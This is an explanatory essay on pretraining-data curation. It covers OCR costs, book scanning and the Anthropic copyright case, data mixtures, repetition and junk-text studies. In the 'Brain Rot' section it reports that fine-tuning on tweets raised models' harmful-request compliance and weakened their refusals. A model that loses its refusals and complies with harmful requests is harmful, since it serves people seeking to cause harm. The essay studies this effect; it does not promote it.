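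| Program | Method | Seconds per page | Time for a million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| pypdfium2 | Parser | 0.0043 | 1.2 hours |
| PyMuPDF4LLM | Parser with more structure | 0.19 | 52 hours |
| Docling, after tuning | Layout model | 1.39 | 386 hours |
| RolmOCR | Vision-language model | 0.19 | 54 hours |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because RolmOCR ran on an H100, an expensive graphics processor, and the other tools ran on ordinary ones. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, processing a million pages would cost about $134. That is cheap for one library but not for 1.29 billion PDFs, many of which have hundreds of pages.

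Hugging Face considered OCR with a vision-language model the most accurate approach but couldn't afford to run it on every file. It trained a classifier to pick out the files that needed OCR and sent the rest to Docling, which had done best when the team trained small models on each program's output. In the team's hand-labelled sample, 10 per cent of the complete files and 36 per cent of the truncated ones needed OCR. The classifier scored 0.71 on F1, a measure that combines the share of needed files it found with the share of its picks that were right, while an existing tool scored 0.67. The test set had only about 45 files that needed OCR, so the difference may be due to chance.

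A small error rate per character produces many wrong words. If a program reads 99 per cent of characters correctly and its errors are independent, it gets about one five-letter word in 20 wrong (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Cargnelutti and colleagues report two automatic quality scores for Harvard's books instead of a character error rate, which would require correct transcriptions to compare with. Google's score averaged 88.4 out of 100. The second, from a program that checks whether passages look like valid text in a known language, averaged 88.2. The two agree well overall but differ by about 10 points for books from the 18th and 20th centuries, and the researchers could not fully explain why. I would not read either score as the percentage of words transcribed correctly.

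Both scores can also miss errors that produce real words. Printers before about 1800 used a long s that resembles an f, so a program can misread "sail" as "fail". A third measure compares the number of tokens in a book with the number expected for its word count. Low scores on this measure helped find volumes made up mostly of tables, graphs or sheet music, where text recognition had largely failed.

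### Repairing the layout

Even correctly recognised text still contains chapter titles, page numbers and line-break hyphens from the printed page. For example, if page 143 of an old handbook on steam heating ends mid-sentence, the raw text might read "close the valve before STEAM HEATING 143 refilling the boi- ler". A model trained on many such pages would learn to interrupt sentences with chapter titles.

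Cargnelutti and colleagues cleaned the text of books line by line. They used a language model to label 235,168 lines by type, such as paragraph text, heading or page number, then trained a much smaller model on those labels. The smaller model matched the labels 71 per cent of the time. The team combined its predictions with rules about position and punctuation to rejoin broken words and paragraphs and, where possible, remove page numbers and running heads. Processing 860,000 volumes took about five days on a single desktop-class Apple chip.

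The repair partly succeeded. The small model identified only 11.6 million page numbers and running heads in about 335 million pages, so a great many probably remain. Sentence boundaries improved much more. The number of volumes whose detected sentences averaged at least 500 characters fell from 3,001 to 480. The team released the original text along with the repaired version so that later builders can attempt the repair again.

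Hugging Face used a simpler method for PDFs. Its program compares the top and bottom lines across pages, ignoring differences in digits, and deletes any pattern that recurs on enough pages. Small models scored best when the team deleted all tables, but only two of the tests required reading a table. The team therefore distrusted the tests and deleted only broken tables. Anyone who wants a model to understand scientific results has good reason to keep intact tables too.

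Some corpus builders also remove reference lists. These consist mostly of names, journal titles and page numbers, and a model may learn from them to produce plausible citations to papers that don't exist. The usual method is to find the heading "References" and cut everything after it, which also removes any appendix that follows. Papers on arXiv are easier to process because many come with the LaTeX source used to produce the PDF. The source marks up the bibliography separately and contains the formulas as text, so they don't have to be recognized from the PDF.

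Builders need to be careful when applying quality filters to scientific papers and books. The prompt behind Hugging Face's main educational classifier gives its highest marks to text suited to primary or grade school and treats advanced concepts as a limitation. Filtering with this classifier gave the best test scores, at a threshold that removed 93.5 per cent of the text. A filter based on a second prompt, which explicitly favoured academic research, did hardly better than no filter. The team suggests this may be because none of its tests required expert knowledge. If so, the tests could not have measured the value of research papers, and a builder who chose a filter by those results would discard most of the papers.

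### Copies and editions

The same PDF often appears in many places on the web. Removing exact copies of the extracted text cut Hugging Face's PDF collection by around half. Duplicates are much less common among library books, but a library may own several printings of one work, and text-recognition errors make the text of every scan slightly different.

To find duplicate volumes, Cargnelutti and colleagues used Simhash, a near-duplicate search based on short character sequences. They grouped volumes with identical Simhash codes, then separated any that were in different languages or differed in length by 15 per cent or more. The remaining groups contained 73,797 volumes but only 32,431 distinct texts, so about 41,000 volumes (3.8 per cent) were surplus. The team checked 100 groups by hand and found that 97 were correct.

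The researchers listed the likely duplicates but did not delete them. A second edition that corrects a wrong dosage differs from the first by a few characters, and a program that keeps one copy at random may keep the error. Keeping the latest edition makes sense for reference works.

### Anthropic's book project

Court records describe in unusual detail how Anthropic, a frontier developer, collected books. In January 2023 one of its co-founders argued that books could teach models "how to write well" instead of imitating "low quality internet speak". Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* takes the remark from the Washington Post's reporting on unsealed documents. It is the plainest known statement by a leading developer that books are better than web text. But the remark is about style and doesn't show that Anthropic kept forum text out of its corpora. Reddit has sued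 the company for allegedly taking its users' posts.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. He took at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen that June, and the company took at least two million more from a similar site in July 2022. These totals include duplicates, and the collections held five copies of one of the plaintiffs' novels.

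Anthropic later became uneasy about training on pirated books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal and practical trouble as possible. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the talks lapse, and his team instead bought millions of printed books, many of them used, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text.

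In an internal document quoted in Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know*, Anthropic described Project Panama as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and said it did not want the work known.

Engineers then chose subsets of the library for particular models. They removed headers, footers and page numbers, and could drop duplicate books. They also compared the effects of using more, fewer or different books. According to the order, Anthropic came to regard books as the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model, and it particularly valued writing that an editor would approve of. Anthropic spent heavily on books, but the results of its comparisons are not public. It produced a spreadsheet of its training mixtures during the case and then withdrew it, so the record does not show how much the books helped.

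Pala, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, which suggests something like $10 a book including scanning. At Harvard's average length, a billion tokens would take about 4,100 books and cost about $41,000. Running OCR on the same pages would cost only about $200 at the speed and rental price assumed above, so nearly all the money would go on buying and scanning the books. Modern books are probably shorter than Harvard's, which would raise the cost per token.

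### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company argued that its copying was fair use, which American law allows without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. They are more likely to favour a transformative use, which does something new with the work and doesn't merely replace it.

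In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on three activities. He held that using books to train models was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative" and comparing it to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. Scanning purchased books was fair use on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought and destroyed, so the number of copies did not grow. Building a permanent library from pirated files was not fair use, and later training on some of the books did not excuse it.

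The ruling came from a district court, so other judges need not follow it. The authors did not claim that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had given users any infringing text, and Alsup wrote that such a claim would make a different case. He also distinguished the case from an earlier Delaware decision, in which a judge rejected fair use for a company that had trained a legal search tool to compete with the owner of the training text.

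The pirated library still exposed Anthropic to huge damages, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that owners have claimed about 91 per cent of them. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that the judge overruled objections that the sum was too small and awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested.

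Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, and because of the settlement, no higher court will review Alsup's ruling in this case, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). About 350 authors opted out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), and some authors and publishers are pursuing their own suits.

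At $3,000 a book, a billion tokens would cost about $12 million, roughly 300 times the estimate for buying and scanning. The ruling therefore gives American developers a strong reason to buy used books. Pala explains that European law instead allows text and data mining under certain conditions but lets rights holders opt out, and that older books rarely include an opt-out because they predate the rule.

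### The market for old books

Booksellers have noticed more bulk buying in 2026, though it is unclear who is behind it. Antiquarian dealers in Europe told reporters about large orders from the Canadian company Zoom Books, mostly for non-fiction and academic titles from the 1970s. The company denied taking part in digitising and destroying books for AI.

Old books appeal to builders because people wrote them. *AI firms are quietly buying and destroying millions of printed books* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes the book database ISBNdb promoting print from before 2022 as free of machine-written text, with orders of up to a million books. ISBNdb later said it had only been testing demand and had not launched the service, according to Dagens' *Fury as AI's hunger for data destroys rare books*, so the promotion is weak evidence of an established trade. The Dagens article also notes that nobody has shown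 that all the unusual orders ended in destructive scanning. Destroying one copy of a common paperback loses little, but some obscure local histories and small academic editions survive in very few copies.

### Faults in papers and books

Text from a book or paper published before 2022 may still include machine-written prose if a vision-language model transcribed it. Hugging Face found that when a page was blank or contained only pictures, RolmOCR sometimes produced several fluent paragraphs that were not on the page. This happened on about 0.1 per cent of pages. At that rate, a collection the size of Harvard's, with 394 million pages, would gain about 394,000 pages of invented text.

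The invented passages all began the same way, so the team searched for that opening and had a second model check each suspect page. This method catches only patterns that someone has already noticed. Hugging Face warns that such models can also make up names and tables, which are much harder to find. To look for these errors, a corpus builder can run a different text-recognition program on a sample of pages and read the places where the two outputs differ.

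Text-recognition errors can create false technical terms. The best-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which isn't a real technique. The phrase appears to have arisen when software read across the columns of articles from the 1950s, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. It later appeared in published papers, possibly helped by a translation error, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost the same. Language models have since reproduced it. A spelling checker won't catch this error because each word is spelled correctly. It is better to compare the extracted text with the page's column layout, and to look for technical phrases that appear in scanned documents but in no glossary or textbook.

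Peer review doesn't keep out every false result, and journals retract papers for honest mistakes as well as for fraud. Corpus builders can check each paper's DOI, a permanent identifier, against Retraction Watch's public database of retractions. Copies on personal websites often lack a DOI, so builders should match titles and authors too. Publishers often stamp "RETRACTED" across every page, but a cleaning program that deletes text repeated on every page may well delete the warning and keep the paper.

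Retraction can also take years, so a clean result from the database doesn't show that a paper is sound. Some fabricated papers can be recognized by odd synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which come from software that disguises copied text. Screening programs search for lists of these phrases, but they miss fabricated papers written in normal English, which chatbots have made much easier to produce.

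Machine-written text has entered genuine papers as well. Kobak and colleagues estimated that models had helped write at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024, by comparing the frequency of words that chatbots overuse, such as "delves", with the trend before ChatGPT. This method measures a whole collection and can't identify individual papers. To do that, a builder needs a detector, which has the error rates described earlier. A date cut-off is more practical here than on the web because journals record when they publish, but many of the abstracts written with a model's help may report sound work by researchers who wanted help with their English.

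Public-domain books are often outdated. Most of Harvard's collection predates antibiotics and the discovery of DNA's structure. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn of inaccurate information, racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. Standard quality and toxicity filters are likely to pass a well-written medical chapter that recommends mercury, or a polite argument that some races are unfit to govern themselves.

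Catalogue data is more useful for finding these. Harvard's release gives a date and a model-predicted subject for most volumes, so a builder could drop medicine and science from before 1950 while keeping the novels. However, about a third of the volumes have no date that the team considered valid, a modern date may belong to a reprint, and librarians have not checked the subject labels volume by volume. Old attitudes occur in novels and histories as much as in science. To address them, a builder could have a language model flag passages for people to read, or put the date at the start of each book so that the model being trained might learn that the book's claims belong to their time.

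## Setting the proportions and what curated text gains in efficiency

A corpus builder with filtered web pages, papers, books and code still has to decide how much of each to use. The good sources are small, so giving them more weight means repeating them, and giving the web less weight means discarding readable pages. The right balance depends on how much a model gains from repeated pages and how much poor pages harm it.

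### How OLMo 3's developers chose their mixture

*Olmo 3* gives the size of each source before and after mixing:

| Source | Pool (billions of tokens) | Mixture (billions of tokens) | Average passes | Share of pool | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 | 87% | 76% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 | 10% | 14% |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 6.9% |
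| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The average number of passes is the mixture figure divided by the pool figure, so training on the full mixture repeats arXiv text about 2.4 times on average. The largest increases went to mathematical web pages and code. The academic PDFs got less than one full pass, and Wikipedia got about two thirds of one. General web pages still make up three quarters of the text.

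Because text is ranked by quality within each topic, as described earlier, some web pages are repeated many times even when the average number of passes is low. Suppose a topic averages 0.55 passes and its top 5 per cent of text appears seven times. That text then makes up 0.05 × 7 / 0.55, or nearly two thirds, of the training text on the topic.

To find the proportions, the team trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens in randomly varied mixtures. They used about five models per source or topic, so the 24 web topics would need about 120. For each test, they fitted an equation that predicts the score from the proportions. They then searched for the mixture with the highest predicted average score, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. When a source was added later, they treated the existing mixture as a single source with fixed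 proportions so they didn't have to repeat the whole search.

Such a search takes little compute. Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so training 120 of the tiny models takes about 6.5 × 10^19. Training the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model took about 10^24, over ten thousand times as many.

The search greatly increased the share of science and software in the web text. With one-billion-parameter models, the new web mixture reduced the bits needed to encode each byte of test answers by 0.056 on average. It did worse than the natural proportions on 13 of 54 tests, but never by more than 0.035 bits per byte.

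The best proportions also depend on the tests. The team tuned separate mixtures for three kinds of test and compared them on the same measure, where lower is better:

| Mixture | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Tuned for general questions | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Tuned for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Tuned for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
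| Tuned for all three | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Every tuned mixture beat the natural proportions on all three measures. The developers attribute the all-round mixture's slightly worse scores to trade-offs, but the mixture tuned for mathematics beat it on two of the measures, so the search doesn't seem to have found the best compromise. None of the measures tests prose style, so a search like this one would give little support for including novels because they are well written.

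Small sources can have more effect in midtraining. The developers put 5 billion tokens of their best academic PDFs into that stage. These tokens made up 5 per cent of the midtraining text, but would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the main mixture.

### How far repetition can stretch curated text

Suppose a builder has 1 trillion tokens of curated text and plans to train on 15 trillion, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Four passes over the curated text supply 4 trillion tokens, or 27 per cent of the run. The other 11 trillion must come from other sources, unless the builder makes 15 passes over the curated text.

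The usual advice to stop at about four passes over the same text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, varying the amount of text and the number of passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

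They also fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U R\* (1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant, which came out at about 15. For 1 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Equivalent in fresh tokens (trillions) | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
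| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 65% |
| 15 | 10.1 | 41% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |

Each pass over the same text is worth a little less than the one before, with no sudden drop after the fourth. No amount of repetition can make a trillion tokens worth more than 16 trillion fresh ones.

By this estimate, a run made up entirely of curated text would get the benefit of about 10 trillion fresh curated tokens. Whether that beats 15 trillion tokens of filtered web text depends on how much better the curated text is, which can't be calculated from the formula because the experiments compared C4 only with more C4. The formula also overestimates the benefit of extreme repetition, since it doesn't account for some models that made 44 passes and got worse partway through training.

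Muennighoff and colleagues found two other ways to cope with a shortage of data. One is to train a smaller model for more passes over it. With 25 billion unique tokens, a model 27 per cent smaller than the usual rule recommends reached a lower loss with the same amount of compute. The other is to mix Python code into the English text, which could double the effective amount of data, even on tests that involved no programming.

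The shortage is likely to get worse. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that web text grows roughly linearly while the compute used for training grows exponentially. Good text is especially scarce in medicine, mathematics and languages other than English.

### How much computing cleaner text saves

The best-known figure for the savings comes from the DCLM project, in which Li, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of their filtered web text. It scored 64 per cent on MMLU, against 66 per cent for Llama 3 8B, and the two did about equally well over 53 language tasks. Training Llama 3 8B took 6.6 times as much computing.

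Filtering does not explain all of that. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, far beyond the point where more text brings quick gains. Developers often do this because a small model is cheap to run. Stopping much earlier would also have saved a lot of computing and lowered the model's scores only modestly. The DCLM model also beat MAP-Neo, previously the best model with open training data, by 6.6 points on MMLU with 40 per cent less computing, but those two models also differ in more than their filters.

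"The FineWeb Datasets" reports a larger saving on MMLU. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed about a tenth as many tokens to match the scores of models trained on C4 or Dolma. MMLU consists of exam questions, though, so this is close to the best case for a filter that favours teaching material.

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), an earlier paper by Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft, helped popularize the idea. It described phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 7 billion tokens. Most of these came from web pages and code selected for educational value, and the rest from textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved about half the problems in HumanEval, more than some open models ten times its size. But it is weak evidence about selecting human text, because GPT-3.5 was a much larger model and the exercises were quite similar to the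 test problems.

These results support strict selection when compute is limited. None of them measures the effect of replacing web pages with papers and books, although Longpre and colleagues found that books and varied web text both help. The savings also shrink when the baseline is another good filter. For example, Reflection AI claimed only a 1.35-fold gain over DCLM's classifier.

### Junk text and the size of a model

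Poor text might also make a model less capable by taking up room in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, tested this with invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts a model could have learned. A well-trained model stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

They then mixed in junk, which consisted of biographies of a huge number of other people that the model saw too rarely to learn. When junk made up seven eighths of the tokens, a model that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored as little as one twentieth of what it stored without the junk. Showing the useful facts more often closed most of the gap. Mohri and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their finding that poor text harms small models most.

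Labelling the sources also recovered much of the lost capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li put a marker, such as a website's name, at the start of every useful document. They did not tell the model that the marker meant anything, but it learned that marked documents contained facts that came up again. Corpora that keep page addresses could add such labels with very little work. However, junk on the real web is much less uniform than invented biographies, and a site's name is a weak indicator of a particular page's quality.

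Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a random document from a pretraining corpus is mostly rubbish, and that models are so large partly because they have to compress all of it. With much cleaner data, he expects that a model of around a billion parameters could hold a "cognitive core" that reasons well and looks up most facts when needed.

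Allen-Zhu and Li's results support part of this, since junk data reduced how much knowledge their models stored. At two bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model could store about 250 megabytes, so it couldn't memorise much of the web anyway. But Allen-Zhu and Li tested how well models store facts, while Karpathy's prediction is about reasoning. It also isn't clear how little knowledge a model can store and still reason well, because choosing what to look up requires some knowledge of the subject.

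### The "Brain Rot" study

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, tested whether junk text can damage abilities that a model already has. They further trained four chat models (Llama 3 8B Instruct and three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on Twitter posts. The posts came from a collection of one million that the paper dates to 2010.

The team defined junk in two ways:

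- By engagement, junk posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts were over 100 tokens long and had no more than 500.
- By content, junk posts had superficial subjects, such as conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, or an attention-seeking style. GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts, and its labels matched those of graduate students 76 per cent of the time.

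The collection had only 1.22 million tokens of long control posts, so the team used about the same amount of junk. They trained each model for three passes over its posts, followed by a short round of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

The researchers varied the share of junk in the training data for Llama 3 8B Instruct. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the model was told to reason through step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and a higher score means a riskier answer.

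| Test and definition of junk | Original model | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, engagement | 77.2 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 57.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, content | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| RULER, engagement | 93.9 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 86.1 | 81.6 | 71.0 |
| RULER, content | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.2 |
| AdvBench risk, engagement | 61.4 | 77.6 | 91.6 | 80.2 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
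| AdvBench risk, content | 61.4 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 84.4 |

Reasoning and long-text scores fell steadily as the share of junk rose when junk was defined by engagement. Under the content definition, they barely changed until the text was all junk, and including 20 per cent better posts was enough to prevent the damage. Builders are more likely to have the content definition in mind, so the headline fall from 74.9 to 57.2 overstates the harm they usually worry about.

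The safety results are harder to interpret because risk rose sharply even when the training data contained no junk. This fits earlier findings that almost any further training can weaken a chat model's refusals. Scores on a personality questionnaire also changed a lot. The psychopathy score was 2.2 for the original model, 33.5 after training on the long, less popular posts, and 75.7 after training on the short, popular ones.

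Most of the wrong answers on ARC-Challenge came from models that skipped some or all of the reasoning. After training on short, popular posts, the model answered without any reasoning in 84 per cent of the failures. A model trained on very short texts may have learned to write very short answers without losing the ability to reason.

To test this explanation, Xing and colleagues had the model criticise and redo its own answers. That reduced the skipping but did not improve accuracy. Criticism from the stronger GPT-4o-mini did help, though GPT-4o-mini may have supplied some of the missing reasoning. Further instruction tuning, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, still left the model 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is not limited to format, but their attempted repairs were small by the standards of normal post-training.

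Popularity mattered separately from length. Choosing junk tweets by popularity alone lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 16.6 points compared with its control, while choosing them by shortness alone lowered it by 10. The study didn't test Reddit posts, and a tweet with over 500 reactions is very different from a long Reddit answer with five votes. If the popularity result did carry over to Reddit, a minimum number of votes would be a poor way to select good training text.

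The study's setup also differs greatly from pretraining. It took models that had already finished training and briefly trained them further on tweets alone, whereas forum text in a pretraining corpus is mixed with trillions of other tokens. Dolma's length rule would have removed nearly all of the short, popular posts. The results are a stronger reason to keep such text out of the last stages of training than to remove all of it from the corpus.

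### The case for leaving the web unfiltered

Mohri and colleagues trained models from scratch and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fixed the text and looked for the best model they could train on it, however much computing that took, whereas most filter studies fix the amount of computing and look for the best text.

The researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the unfiltered DCLM pool, which was crawled before 2023. They made five filtered versions of the smallest sample and trained models on each for many different lengths of time. Models across all the experiments had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers tuned weight decay, a setting that shrinks parameters slightly during training and makes repeated text less harmful.

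The models were compared by their average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic educational text in Cosmopedia. All three are much cleaner than a raw crawl, so this test text should have favoured the filtered versions.

Even after 100 billion tokens of training, the smallest model still performed worse when trained on the raw sample than on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more also performed worse on the raw sample at first, but after enough passes through the data, it gave better results than all five filtered versions. This happened sooner with larger models. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

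One objection is that the full DCLM pipeline left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, far too few for a billion-parameter model. The team therefore also tested 100 million tokens filtered by that pipeline, more than the RefinedWeb-style rules had left, and the raw sample still did better. It had also done better than the looser filters, which kept up to half of the text.

The team then added junk to the training text, either strings of random letters or additional web pages with the words in random order. Both kinds made the 15-million-parameter model worse. At 330 million parameters, most of the models trained on scrambled pages eventually did better than the model trained on the raw sample alone, including one whose training text was two thirds scrambled. A scrambled sentence about Paris still has "Paris" near "France", so a large enough model can learn something from it.

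A simple mathematical model offers an explanation. Suppose the training text contains several separate tasks, some useful and some not, and a linear model has room for only r independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is then

σ²\_(r+1) + σ²\_(r+2) + … + noise,

where each σ² measures the importance of a pattern, in descending order. A model that is too small has to leave out some patterns, and if junk patterns are strong enough they displace useful ones. A model with room for every pattern loses nothing from the junk. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results as well, since their junk did its damage when capacity or training was short.

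The proof assumes that the model can tell the tasks apart from the input alone. That is a fair description of random strings, but not of a false claim in good prose. For such claims, Mohri and colleagues derive how much a filter improves the log-probability of the right answer:

gain = −ln(p + (1 − p) k).

Here p is the share of relevant text that supports the right answer, and k is the fraction of wrong text the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right text it keeps. In the medical genetics check described earlier, p was about 0.92. At that level, a filter that keeps right pages at twice the rate of wrong ones (k = 0.5) would gain 0.04, and a perfect filter would gain 0.08. With p at 0.5, the first filter would gain 0.29. A filter that judges only style may have k close to 1 and gain almost nothing, and it does harm if it removes a larger share of right pages than of wrong ones.

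### When unfiltered text would win

With a billion-parameter model, a 15-fold larger sample of text needed about 150 times as much training before the raw version outperformed the RefinedWeb-style version. The raw version moved ahead after roughly one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, the raw version never caught up on the largest sample.

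Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the whole DCLM pool of 240 trillion tokens, first with a fixed ratio of 600 training tokens per parameter and then with a fixed four passes over the pool. Both estimates put the crossing near 10^30 operations. At 600 tokens per parameter, that budget would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for 42 passes. With four passes, it would train a model of about 170 trillion parameters.

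The team estimates that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 operations. This estimate relies on a 2025 xAI document, so the largest runs of 2026 may be bigger. The team also cites a forecast of 10^29 operations by 2030, which implies growth of about 2.9 times a year. At that rate, runs would reach 10^30 in about 2032.

The projection could easily be wrong by a large factor. The billion-parameter model needed about 6 × 10^20 operations to reach its crossing on the largest sample, and the projection assumes the trend holds up to more than a billion times that number. On the larger samples, the researchers compared raw text only with the RefinedWeb-style rules, not with a quality classifier. The small samples also contained few duplicates, unlike the full crawl, which has many, and the pool predates most machine-written text. The researchers did not test post-training or models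 that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many current systems do.

### Repeating good text instead

A developer with spare compute could keep the strict filter and train repeatedly on the text that passes it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM's filtered text with one pass over the RefinedWeb-style text it came from, which is ten times larger, so the total amount of training was the same. Training on the repeated text gave better results at every compute budget tested, up to a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens, provided the weight decay was adjusted.

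With the usual weight decay, the largest model scored 48.9 on DCLM's Core tests after ten passes, compared with 55.0 after a single pass over ten times as much equally filtered text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 52.3. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of passes. Filtered text lost at least as much value from repetition as other text did, but it started out good enough that it still gave better results.

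They also varied how many copies of each document they included. When they needed only 138 billion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens, one copy of each top-ranked document worked best. When they had only about twice as much text as they needed, including more documents and repeating the best ones worked better. The developers of OLMo 3 used much the same approach with their web pages.

The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues expect that if text became much scarcer than computing power, repeating the strictly filtered set many times would work less well than making a few passes over the larger one. Mohri and colleagues studied that situation, and they accept that filtering still matters when computing power is limited.

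*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks pages by their similarity to test questions and finds that the best share of text to keep rises with the amount of computing. For a RefinedWeb-style pool, the share was proportional to C^0.14, where C is the number of operations, and the formula gives the top 10 per cent at 10^23 operations. For Nemotron-CC, the exponent was 0.25 and the best share at the same budget was 30 per cent.

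If those trends continued, a developer should keep the whole RefinedWeb-style pool at about 10^30 operations of training compute, and the whole of Nemotron-CC at only about 10^25. The first figure happens to match the projection by Mohri and colleagues, but the second is 100,000 times lower, so such extrapolations depend heavily on the pool. Rule-based filters had also already cleaned the RefinedWeb-style pool, so keeping all of it is not the same as using a raw crawl.

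### Which approach suits which budget

The DCLM corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens gives a rough idea of where strict filtering stops being enough. A run that makes the most of its computing uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who want a smaller model that is cheaper to run use many more, and the 600 that Mohri and colleagues assumed is a recent example. The table shows the largest run that the corpus could supply:

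| Passes over 3.8 trillion tokens | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 600 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^24 operations |
| 10 | 4 × 10^26 operations | 1.4 × 10^25 operations |

With a training budget below the one in the first row, a builder has enough strictly filtered text and little reason to add worse pages. Nearly all academic work and most open models fall in this range, including the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at about 10^24 FLOPs. The case for leaving out worse pages is strongest for very small models, which poor text seems to harm however long they train.

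Between the two rows, repeating the best text with higher weight decay looks better than greatly loosening the filter. The evidence is thinner here, because Fang and colleagues' largest run used only about 2 × 10^22 operations. Repeating the best pages more often than the merely good ones is probably safer than making ten equal passes over everything.

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, larger than those in the table, would need 11 passes over the DCLM corpus at 20 tokens per parameter and 59 at 600. Developers at that scale have good reason to loosen their filters, and better reason to collect more papers, books and code. An extra trillion tokens of good text, used four times, would supply about a tenth of the 41 trillion tokens the run needs at the lower ratio. Dropping the filters entirely would make sense only for runs far larger than any known, and only if the projection holds.

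## Whether cleaner pretraining text makes a model safer

People who say that cleaner pretraining text makes a model safer may mean that the model writes less abusive text, knows less that could help someone cause mass harm, behaves better as an AI system (for example, by refusing dangerous requests), or stays safe when someone trains it further. The case for filtering is strongest for hazardous knowledge. For toxic output, the results depend on whether researchers test the model before or after post-training.

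### Toxic output before post-training

The 2023 *Pretrainer's Guide* is still the broadest public test. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the filters, the sources and the age of the text. For the toxicity filter, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above a chosen threshold.

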